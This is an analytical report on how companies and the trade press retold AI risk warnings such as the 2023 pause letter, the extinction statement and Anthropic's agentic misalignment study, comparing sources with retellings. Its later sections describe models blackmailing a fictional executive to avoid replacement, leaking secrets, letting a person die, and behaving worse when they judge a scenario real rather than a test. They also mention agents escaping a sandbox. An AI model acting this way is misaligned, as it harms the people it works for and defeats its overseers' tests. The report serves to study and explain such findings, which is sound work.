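# How Companies Outside the Frontier Labs Retold AI Risk Warnings to Their Own Audiences

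## The warnings, the companies and how to compare them

Since 2023, AI developers, academic researchers and non-profit organisations have publicly warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophes or escape human control. Other companies then explained those warnings to their own customers, clients and investors in blog posts, client notes, trade articles and filings. This report calls such an explanation a retelling, and the statement, study or incident report behind it the source warning. A retelling is usually shorter than its source and meant for a different reader, so some change is to be expected. Judging which changes matter is harder, and depends on who gave the warning and exactly what they warned of.

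### Developers and downstream companies

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. A downstream company builds on those models, sells products around them, advises on them or reports on them, but does not develop them.

The downstream companies are a mixed group. Credo AI sells software that helps firms govern their use of AI. The security vendor Malwarebytes sells protection against malicious software. Its *OpenAI's agent escaped its sandbox during a security test* (2026) explained an incident at OpenAI to readers it assumed might not know what OpenAI is. The law firm Jones Walker has written about the AI risks companies disclose in their filings, particularly cyberattacks and dependence on suppliers. Booz Allen Hamilton is a consultancy, and Gartner is an analyst firm that sells research to technology buyers. The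 trade press writes for people in a particular industry. These firms also supply one another with material. *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*, a 2023 article in the trade publication InformationWeek, includes comments from Booz Allen's head of responsible AI and Credo AI's head of product, whose employers were then working together on "responsible AI" services.

Some firms can both issue warnings and retell them. Microsoft sells access to other developers' models, including Anthropic's, through its cloud platform, but it also develops its own. Outlook Business reported in *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* that Microsoft had announced a "superintelligence team" under Mustafa Suleyman only days after OpenAI published a warning on the subject. A Microsoft post about AI risk could therefore be a source warning or a retelling, and one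 has to read it to find out which. Mixed roles are common among the very large companies that develop general-purpose AI. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) classified 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found 15 that develop it in some capacity, but this was the main role for only four of them.

### Alignment, misalignment and catastrophic risk

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend. Suppose a shop gives its refund requests to an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out many steps with little human direction. An aligned agent pays the refunds the shop would want to pay and turns down the rest.

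Misalignment means that a system acts against the goals or values of its designers or users. For example, a shop might score its AI agent on how many requests it closes, and the agent might learn to close them unread. Nobody has broken in, and the software is running without a fault. If a thief stole the agent's password and paid himself refunds, the shop would also lose money, but it would have a security problem rather than an alignment problem. Better passwords would stop the thief but wouldn't keep the agent from closing requests unread.

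Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to a society. An example would be a terrorist group using an AI model to help design a pathogen that kills millions. Existential risk is the extreme case, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The threshold for a catastrophe varies between studies. In the expert survey that Saeri and colleagues drew on, the examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a large enough financial crash could qualify even if nobody died.

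Misalignment and catastrophe can each occur without the other. In the pathogen case, the model does what its user wants, and only the user is malicious. In the refund case, the model is misaligned, but the damage is small. Warnings about loss of control concern systems capable enough for their misalignment to be catastrophic.

### The source warnings

The retellings draw mostly on a handful of events:

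- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, publishes an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- June 2025: Anthropic publishes tests in which leading models, placed in simulated companies and under pressure, chose harmful actions, as TechTalks reported in *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025).
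- 7 April 2026: Anthropic, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), announces that it will not make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, given the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI (2026) discloses that its models had acted inside the network of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic with a post accusing the labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backs him and puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).
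- 30 November 2026: Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarised the proposal as one in which labs would need safeguards in place before each step up.

The warnings take different forms. An experiment has a set-up and an incident report has a sequence of events, so anybody can check a retelling against them. A statement of concern has little besides its wording and its signatories, so these need some care for the two documents from 2023.

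The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. It warned of harms ranging from propaganda and job losses to "loss of control of our civilization", but its request was narrower, and it expressly excluded a pause on AI development in general. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute added that products already on the market could stay there. According to the same FAQ, the Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories did not help draft it and learned of it when the Institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more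 than 1,100 of them at release and led its report with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the total later passed 31,000. Early on, pranksters added some people who had never signed, and the Institute had to tighten its checks.

The 22-word extinction statement says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety issued it, not the companies whose leaders signed it. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed scientists first, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and then the heads of the labs (Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). Leaders from Meta had not signed. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* page also lists Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and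 its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, as well as Suleyman, who then ran a start-up called Inflection AI. PopSci reported over 350 signatories on the day of release in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

Critics said at once that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already doing. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had addressed the point in the press release, naming malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks and asking governments and industry to confront the danger from future systems as well. In a blunter remark carried by PopSci, he said it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them. It is fair to ask whether the Center's own work strikes that balance, but the claim that the people behind the statement dismissed present harms contradicts what Hendrycks said the day it was released.

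### Five questions

Asking the same five questions about a warning and its retelling makes them easier to compare: who gave the warning, what harm they warned of, what would cause it, under what conditions it would happen, and what action they asked for.

In comparing who was behind each warning, this report treats authors and signatories separately because the two are easy to confuse. Entrepreneur, in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, told its readers that Musk and a group of AI experts "wrote" the pause letter, although Musk was a signatory, not an author.

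The comparison should also separate the harm from its cause. Extinction could come from people misusing AI or from people losing control of it, and the remedies have little in common. The 2023 statement doesn't give a cause, so if a retelling of it does, someone has added it. The Center deliberately kept the statement short to make concern easier to voice, and a text that hundreds of people can sign is unlikely to contain a detailed mechanism. The Marketing AI Institute, which trains marketers, remarked in *Apocalypse Now?* that it remained unclear how AI could ever reach the point of threatening extinction.

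Conditions are the limits on a claim, such as "in a simulation", "with certain safeguards switched off" or "for systems above a given size". They tend to be the dullest words in a source, so they are easy to cut.

Some of the odder mismatches concern what action the warnings called for. Susannah Shattuck, Credo AI's head of product, told InformationWeek that the pause letter had got the response to long-term risk wrong, and that the extinction statement potentially had too, because the answer "should not be to stop development of these systems". The letter had asked for a temporary stop to one class of training runs, and the statement had not asked for any stop.

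*AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’*, a short item in the trade publication IT Brew from 5 June 2023, is a good first case because it is careful. The table compares it with the statement.

| Question | Center for AI Safety's statement | IT Brew's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who warned? | The Center, with over 350 signatories | The Center and 350+ signatories in the text; "AI CEOs" in the headline |
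| Of what harm? | Human extinction | Human extinction, with the sentence quoted whole |
| From what cause? | AI, with no mechanism given | Artificial general intelligence (machines with human-level ability at most tasks), and companies that press on because they are competing |
| Under what conditions? | None: no date, no probability, no level of capability | Many experts think such machines are a distant prospect |
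| Asking for what action? | Priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war | The same, followed by Altman's separate ideas about licensing AI and the objection that they favour a few companies |

Most of the right-hand column is accurate, and readers can check the rest against the whole sentence. The additions about general intelligence and licensing are context, and the item mostly presents them that way. Gartner analyst Avivah Litan made the remark about competition to Computerworld, so IT Brew's readers were getting a secondhand comment on the warning.

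Two of IT Brew's changes matter more. The Center headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn", but IT Brew's headline has chief executives warning about what they themselves are bringing in. This makes a statement by a broad group, many of them academics, read something like a confession by an industry. The item then closes with an analysis from the Tow Center, a journalism research group, which found that the media gave existential risk too much room compared with inequality and other short-term harms, but it omits Hendrycks's remarks on present harms. A reader could easily conclude that the people behind the statement had not thought about those harms.

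A difference between the two columns is not a fault in itself, because retellers have to cut and their readers often need background that the source left out. We judge a retelling by whether someone who read only that version would come away with a false belief about what the source warned of or who gave the warning. IT Brew's text does well by that test, but its headline does less well.

### What evidence exists

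There are three kinds of evidence on retellings, and none covers every question. Individual documents, such as IT Brew's item, are the most direct. They show what a company told its audience on a given day, but not how common a practice is.

Studies of company reports are much broader. Saeri and colleagues collected 539 public documents from their 200 companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged, meaning that it publicly recognised the risk as real or relevant. A language model did the first coding and people checked every classification. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, read by hand 444 risk statements from the annual filings that US listed companies must make. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) grades statements in annual reports by how specific they are, and classes a sentence as boilerplate if it could appear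 unchanged in any other company's report. All three studies cover what companies disclose about their own exposure, not how vendors explain someone else's warnings to customers.

The third kind is an experiment in which researchers show members of the public a message about AI, then measure what they believe or support. Only an experiment can show that a wording changed anyone's mind, and only for the wording it tested.

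A brief search of preprints and the open web in December 2026 found no study that systematically coded vendor blogs for how they retell AI risk warnings, though the search could have missed one. The closest work is by Saeri and colleagues, who accepted official company blog posts but excluded marketing material and advice to other firms on managing AI risk, the two categories where most vendor retellings would fall. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied the developers, analysing how leading generative AI companies write about safety. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) coded 498 press articles by hand, but it covered the use of AI in Danish companies, not warnings about AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the large-scale study of public discussion of AI as still a relatively small field.

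Blog posts that drop a condition from a warning prove that some companies did this, but they can't show how common it was, because the total number of retellings is unknown. The sample is also likely to overrepresent bad retellings, since people share and keep the ones that went memorably wrong, while an accurate client note from the same week attracts no comment.

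## Misattribution: who issued the warning and why

Misattribution means crediting a warning, or a motive for it, to the wrong person or body. Naming someone who only signed a warning as its author is a factual error. Letting one famous person stand for a whole group is often shorthand, and whether it misleads depends on the rest of the text. A writer can also assign a motive without evidence. Claims about motive are the hardest to check, because a financial interest is usually easy to find, but it is hard to show that it affected what somebody said.

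### The pause letter

Two pieces for business audiences attributed the 2023 pause letter to Elon Musk. Ryan On Bike's *A Call to Pause AI Development?*, an episode of a web series by the marketer Ryan Draving, called the text "Elon Musk's open letter", introduced a passage from it with "Musk wrote", and referred to the other signatories as Musk's co-signers. *Why the Elon Musk Open Letter on AI Misses the Mark* (Siefert, 2023), published on the cloud industry analyst site Cloud Wars, said Musk, Steve Wozniak, Andrew Yang and others had "released" the letter. Neither piece mentions the Future of Life Institute, whose staff wrote the letter.

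Other outlets shortened the story without getting it wrong. Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk Open Letter Urges Pause On AI* has a misleading headline, but the article says that Musk signed the letter. Fortune (2023) called the proposal an "Elon Musk–backed plan" in a photo caption, which is true, though a hurried reader might think the plan was his. Time's headline for Perrigo (2023), *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, used his name accurately simply by saying that he signed. So did the headline of Shteriova (2023), *Open Letter Signed By Elon Musk Asks for 6-Month AI Pause*, on the web-services site Website Planet, and her first sentence also credited the Institute.

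Some companies that advise businesses also attributed the letter correctly. The Marketing AI Institute led with Musk and Wozniak, then immediately said that the non-profit had published the letter. The consultancy BCG began with the Future of Life Institute and interviewed its chief AI ethics officer, Steven Mills. He observed that the signers were mostly academics and policymakers, not people at the companies building the models, which Draving's version did not mention.

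Christopher Penn, co-founder of the consultancy Trust Insights, correctly identified who issued the letter and then offered a motive for it. In *Mind Readings*, Penn (2023) told viewers that 86% of the Institute's funding came from Musk's foundation, citing the EU's transparency register. He said that Musk had tried to take over OpenAI in 2018, that the board had turned him down, and that the letter served his grudge. Penn called it astroturfing, meaning a fake grassroots campaign, although he allowed that some signatories sincerely believed what they had signed.

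The funding share is evidence that Musk could have influenced the Institute, but it doesn't show that he did, or that the staff who wrote the letter shared his quarrel. The dates also weaken Penn's explanation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in a critical review of the research on existential risk that Musk was calling AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, four years before the grudge. Draving had a different theory, which he labelled "wild speculation", that Musk wanted six months for his own AI to catch up. It had some basis, since the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) mentioned reports that Musk was backing a ChatGPT competitor. But Musk said in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to the pause, according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I.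 pause*. If that was true, he was hardly counting on the extra time, though he would have had reason to say this either way.

People who misattribute a warning do not always dismiss it. Draving distrusted Musk but still thought the proposal was a step in the right direction. The Cloud Wars panel was harsher. One member suspected that many of the people behind the letter wanted to stay in the news, and another called the idea of a pause "preposterous".

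### The extinction statement

A search in December 2026 found no vendor post that called the extinction statement OpenAI's. Writers usually made a subtler change by putting the executives first, which made the statement look like the industry's own. In the New York Times, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) opened with industry leaders warning about technology "they were building". TechRadar (2023) began with "the people building the world's most advanced AI" and compared them to a carmaker yelling at departing customers that the car may kill them. PopSci put "Big Tech" in its headline. All three credited the Center for AI Safety in the text, but the carmaker comparison fits only signatories who build AI, such as Sam Altman, and makes no sense for a signatory who is a climate scientist.

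Trade publications with less space attributed the statement more accurately. RetailWire's *OpenAI CEO among tech leaders saying AI poses an existential risk* said in one sentence that Altman was among more than 350 signatories of a statement from a non-profit. InformationWeek reported that the Center unveiled the text and the executives signed it. The Marketing AI Institute wrote that AI leaders had "released" the statement, then added that they had done so through the Center, which is a little imprecise but wouldn't mislead many people.

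Quartz correctly named the Center for AI Safety as the statement's publisher but wrongly listed Yann LeCun as a signatory alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was one of the best-known sceptics about extinction risk. The mistake may have arisen because the three men shared the 2018 Turing Award. The Center counted three Turing Award winners among its signatories, but the third was the cryptographer Martin Hellman. According to Ryan On a Bike, LeCun's name had also appeared on the earlier pause letter, which he had not signed.

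The clearest error about who issued the statement comes from a critic of the industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, wrote that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had published it as an open letter, when they had only signed it. Nicolas Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, so companies with something to sell are not the only ones to make this mistake.

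The error changes the meaning of the surrounding passage. Kayser-Bril was describing a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words. He says she was echoing two chief executives. Bareis and colleagues, who are no less critical of talk of existential risk, say that in the same speech she was echoing the Center. Kayser-Bril's version better supports an argument about corporate strategy, although nothing suggests that he altered the facts on purpose.

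### The argument that the warnings are marketing

Authorship matters because an argument for ignoring the warnings depends on it. Few people set it out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The labs issued the warnings.
2. The warnings benefit the labs.
3. The benefit explains why the labs gave them.
4. Therefore, the warnings can be discounted.

Kayser-Bril argues by comparing AI executives with those in other industries. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. In March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube were still arguing in court that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. The nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors. AI executives, by contrast, volunteered that their products might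 end civilisation.

Kayser-Bril thinks the timing explains this. In early 2023 the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. These were documented problems, and rules against them would cost the companies money. Talk of extinction made such problems look small and let the companies pose as the only people able to control what they had built. He doesn't claim proof of a plot, and thinks it more likely that executives saw the story working and promoted it than that they agreed on it in secret.

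*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists critics' arguments about what a company stands to gain from talk of extinction. Such talk makes its technology sound powerful, which is good publicity, attracts staff and encourages investment. It also gives executives influence over policy. They may get rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, or rules for hypothetical future systems that leave current products alone, while lawmakers have less time for copyright and surveillance. The paper does not measure any of these effects, but most of them are plausible.

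Bristow and colleagues add that academics and charities who talk about existential risk can promote corporate interests without meaning to. This is the best way to repair the first premise, because it hardly matters that a non-profit wrote a statement if the statement advertises OpenAI's products just as well as OpenAI could.

Funding also makes it harder to separate the labs from the non-profits. In 2023 the tech writer Alex Kantrowitz complained that the Center's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be connected with AI executives' calls for regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

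The argument was circulating within a day of the statement's release. Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, called the statement "something like a reverse marketing campaign" and complained that it made AI's dangers seem to arise by themselves, like a virus mutating, when companies were choosing to build the technology. AlgorithmWatch (2025) similarly objected to AI's leading proponents treating superintelligence as inevitable. In May 2026 the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were a way of saying "look over here", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

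### Whether the labs issued the warnings

The pause letter did not come from the frontier labs. They were its target, and the Future of Life Institute wrote in it that decisions about such technology "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Fortune (2023) reported that Altman criticised the letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to pausing (Mollman, 2023), and the Los Angeles Times noted that no executives from the major AI companies had supported the letter. Kayser-Bril finds it telling that executives including Musk called for a moratorium and that none of them kept to it. This is a fair criticism of Musk, but most of the signatories had no large model to stop training.

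The extinction statement was signed by people both inside and outside the labs, so it is inaccurate to call it either independent of the labs or their own. Of the first 50 names on the Center for AI Safety's page, 20 are listed with positions at companies that develop AI models, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. The other 30 include Bill McKibben, who writes about climate change, the climate scientist Alan Robock, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. This split is rough, because the Center chose the order of the names and some of the 30 had other ties to the industry, including Bill Gates and Hinton, who had only just left Google.

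Some later warnings came from inside the labs but were aimed at them. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning that loss of control could lead to extinction. They also wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives" to press ahead and to keep quiet about risks, as MacRumors' *OpenAI Employees Warn of Advanced AI Dangers* (2024) reported. Such criticism would be an unusual way to market the labs. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a similar case.

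Other warnings did come from the labs themselves, such as Anthropic's about Claude Mythos Preview and the call by OpenAI's leaders for limits on superintelligence. These support the marketing argument better than the 2023 documents do.

### Whether the labs benefit

By 2026 people close to the industry were saying that talk of doom had hurt it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed doomers' rhetoric after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Both men had an interest in blaming their critics. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* instead blamed executives for repeatedly telling people that AI could replace them or worse. Executives may still have expected such talk to help them in 2023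 and misjudged its effect.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) contains the most systematic test of the supposed benefits. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't from a neutral party. It examines the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, which is closely related to the marketing argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues divide this argument into four supposed effects and ask whether each one exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

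- **Hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion. The authors find no evidence that warnings caused the rise and think ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry.
- **Executives dominating policy.** Executives are prominent, but they have long been prominent in other industries' policy debates, usually while minimising risks. The authors put it down to power and money.
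- **Companies steering debate towards the future.** The evidence is thin. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images in 2024, Pichai called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers, meanwhile, alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be a strange way to publicise them.
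- **Politicians legislating for the future.** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but concede that there may be some trade-offs. Their conclusion seems right for their examples, though most of these are American. Kayser-Bril's evidence comes from Europe, where von der Leyen praised the American companies' voluntary rules moments after mentioning extinction and, a few months later, pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He shows only that these events happened in that order. Swoboda and colleagues mostly show that nobody has demonstrated a causal link, which is weaker than showing that there isn't one.

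### From benefit to motive

Even if warnings are profitable, that doesn't prove people give them for profit. A doctor who earns a fee for the surgery she recommends may also be right that the patient needs it. To establish a profit motive, one would want to see executives warn when it was profitable and stop when it wasn't.

Altman's record is the nearest thing to such a test. In 2023 he urged the Senate to license AI developers. By 2025 his tone was more optimistic, and he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to an assessment by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The change could suggest that he warned only while licensing looked useful to OpenAI, though the same assessment quotes him warning about AI in 2015, the year he co-founded the company, when it had no product to advertise. He may well have believed his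 warnings and still made self-serving policy requests.

Meta competed for the same engineers and investors as the labs whose leaders signed the extinction statement, but its own leaders did not sign. If frightening the public reliably helped sell AI, one would expect Meta to have done it too. Meta's absence makes a general commercial explanation less likely, but it does not show what any one executive was thinking.

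The tobacco comparison shows that AI executives responded to the threat of regulation differently from cigarette executives, but it doesn't show why. They may have had a new and cleverer strategy, or they may have believed what they said. Kayser-Bril favours the first explanation, partly because he thinks Musk had used a similar strategy before. He writes that in 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block plans for high-speed rail in California. That is some reason to suspect Musk's motives, but not those of Bengio or the Center.

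### From motive to truth

The danger could be real even if the first three premises held and the labs had issued every warning for profit. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online companion to a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, says that executives' schemes have no bearing on whether AI research is on a deadly course, and that readers should judge the arguments about that directly. Griffin, while attacking the companies' motives, also conceded that "the danger is very real indeed".

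The reply is right that a speaker's motives don't determine whether a warning is true, but it is too quick to dismiss them when judging the evidence. Most people can't assess the technical arguments and have to rely on somebody's word, so the speaker's interests are relevant. If a chief executive would have signed whether or not he believed in the danger, his signature is not evidence either way. A sensible reader would ignore it and keep her earlier view. People are wrong to treat a profitable warning as refuted, because the signature gives them no reason to think extinction less likely than before.

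Misattribution matters especially for the extinction statement, whose credibility depends mostly on who signed it. Some signatories outside the AI companies, such as McKibben and Tribe, have no obvious stake in a lab but also no special knowledge of AI. Others are academics who know the field but have no post at a lab, such as Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. A doubtful reader should probably give these academics' names the most weight, and a writer who attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic leaves them out.

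An incident gives people evidence beyond anyone's word. Fortune (2026) suggested that Coxon's warning spread further than earlier ones partly because OpenAI's agents' break-in at Hugging Face had given the public a tangible example. The break-in had happened on another company's network, whatever OpenAI hoped to gain by disclosing it.

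## Dropped conditions: how a test scenario became a reported fact

The evidence an experiment provides depends on how the researchers set it up, and people who read only a retelling know only the details of the setup that it includes. If the retelling leaves out a condition such as "in a simulation", it can mislead readers even when every word is true.

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment is a good case to trace because Anthropic published the set-up and its limits in detail, and journalists, lawyers and vendors were still retelling the results a year later. Agentic misalignment is Anthropic's term for AI models deliberately choosing harmful actions while working as agents.

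### What Anthropic tested

In the main experiments, each model played "Alex", an agent that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without anyone's approval. Anthropic tested 16 models, including its own and others from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In some versions, the instructions gave Alex a harmless goal, usually to serve American interests. The emails then revealed that the company was going to replace Alex with a newer model later that day, that it was changing direction in a way that conflicted with Alex's goal, or both.

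Alex also had information it could misuse. In the blackmail scenario, it found evidence that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair. In the espionage scenario, it held a military contractor's confidential blueprints, and a competitor asked for them.

Anthropic wrote the scenarios so that harm looked like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody above him was reachable in time, and that anyone who took over his job would agree with him. Removing the alternatives let the researchers count one kind of misbehaviour and compare it across models. They also rewrote the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. This is normal in red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures, but it makes the results a poor guide to typical behaviour.

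The table gives blackmail rates for seven of the 16 models, from 100 runs each.

| Model | Threat of replacement and goal conflict | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0 | about 0 |

In the espionage scenario, a goal conflict alone led every model to leak the blueprints, at rates from 4% to 100%. In another scenario, which Anthropic called extremely contrived, most of the ten models it reported on cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die. Simple instructions helped only partly. Telling Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

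The researchers also ran control versions with neither a threat nor a goal conflict. No model blackmailed anyone in these, and only one model leaked anything, in a single run. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments of any company's models, and that it thought the exact scenarios were unlikely but possible.

The 96% is therefore a conditional rate, the share of runs in which Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle given that it was already in this situation. The rate in real offices also depends on how often agents get into such situations:

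rate of blackmail in use ≈ (share of sessions that resemble the test) × (rate of blackmail in the test)

Anthropic measured how often the model resorted to blackmail in the test scenario, not how often similar situations arise in real use. If, hypothetically, one session in a million resembled the test and the model behaved the same way there, a 96% rate would produce about one case of blackmail per million sessions. Nobody knows how common such sessions really are, and they presumably become more common as companies give agents more access and less supervision.

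The artificial setting may have raised or lowered the measured blackmail rate. Anthropic conceded that it had put the important facts right next to each other, so a model might have used the affair simply because it was there. But in 500 further runs, the researchers first asked Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. More realistic tests might therefore show more blackmail, although Anthropic cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior. A retelling that omits the conditions may therefore overstate or understate the risk, and its readers can't tell which.

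### Where the 84% and the 96% came from

Many retellings give a different figure, 84%. It comes from an earlier test in the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on the model. In the test, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails implied that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said its replacement was more capable and shared its values. The rate was higher when the replacement seemed not to share them.

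The nearest match to the May result in the June study is the 86% figure, from a scenario with only a threat of replacement. The scenario behind the 96% figure also included a goal conflict. The May and June figures differ because Anthropic changed the scenario, not because Opus 4 got worse or Anthropic corrected its first figure.

Some early reports kept the conditions. The Decoder gave the 84% with the detail about similar values, and Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived". PC Gamer put the 84% in its headline without conditions, but said in the article that the number needed context and provided that context.

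Later writers merged the two tests. In *Claude Learned Blackmail From Hollywood*, published on the consumer technology site Gadget Review, Freiberger described a pre-release test in which Opus 4 threatened an engineer. He said this happened in up to 96% of scenarios, but that figure comes from the June study, and the threat to the engineer comes from the May test. He also wrote that "it actually happened", which is true of the test, and in one line he attributed the behaviour to ChatGPT, an OpenAI product.

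Anthropic had conflated the two tests first. When its June post recounted the system card's experiment, it replaced the engineer with a company executive. A 2026 post described models blackmailing "engineers" and soon afterwards gave the 96% figure. The mix-up is fairly harmless for a general reader, since both tests were simulations of the same model by the same company. It matters more to anyone trying to work out whether models are getting safer, because they could mistake a difference between the two scenarios for a trend.

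Applying one model's rate to all of them is a worse mistake. In *Teaching Claude Why Rather Than What*, a post on the vendor Apolo's blog, Goltsev (2026) mentioned the stress tests but wrote that flagship models resorted to tactics such as blackmail "in over 95% of cases". Only two of the 16 models exceeded 95%, and only in the version of the test with both pressures.

### Four retellings compared

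The four retellings below come from different kinds of companies. Nolan (2025) reported the study for Fortune three days after its release, in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*. *Agentic misalignment* (2025) is a client note from the law firm DLA Piper. The third retelling comes from EM360Tech, a trade publication for people who buy and run business technology. *Enterprise AI Analysis of Agentic Misalignment* is a sales page from OwnYourAI, which builds custom AI governance systems.

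| Question | Nolan, for Fortune | DLA Piper | EM360Tech | OwnYourAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned? | Anthropic | Unnamed researchers, in "a new study" | Anthropic | Anthropic, with some of the authors' names |
| Of what harm? | Blackmail, espionage and, in an extreme test, a death | Unethical acts by agents, and liability for the companies that deploy them | AI as an insider threat, then data leaks through tools that staff use without permission | Data leaks, compliance breaches and sabotage that cost millions |
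| From what cause? | A threat to the model's goals or existence | The same triggers, acting on statistical patterns in training data | Self-preservation, then loose access permissions | A threat or goal conflict, met with ruthless logic |
| Under what conditions? | Fictional tests that forced a choice between failure and harm | Simulated companies, no ethical option, no misbehaviour in the controls | A simulation with a fictional executive | Simulated companies and controlled experiments |
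| Asking for what action? | Weigh the risk before giving agents work | Human approval, limited access, careful goals, legal advice | Strict access limits, constant monitoring, AI-based security products | Custom governance, starting with a free consultation |

All four mentioned that the events took place in a simulation. Nolan and DLA Piper also reported that the researchers had closed off the ethical options, but EM360Tech and OwnYourAI did not. None of them told readers that Anthropic had tuned the prompts to make Claude misbehave, or that it said it knew of no real cases.

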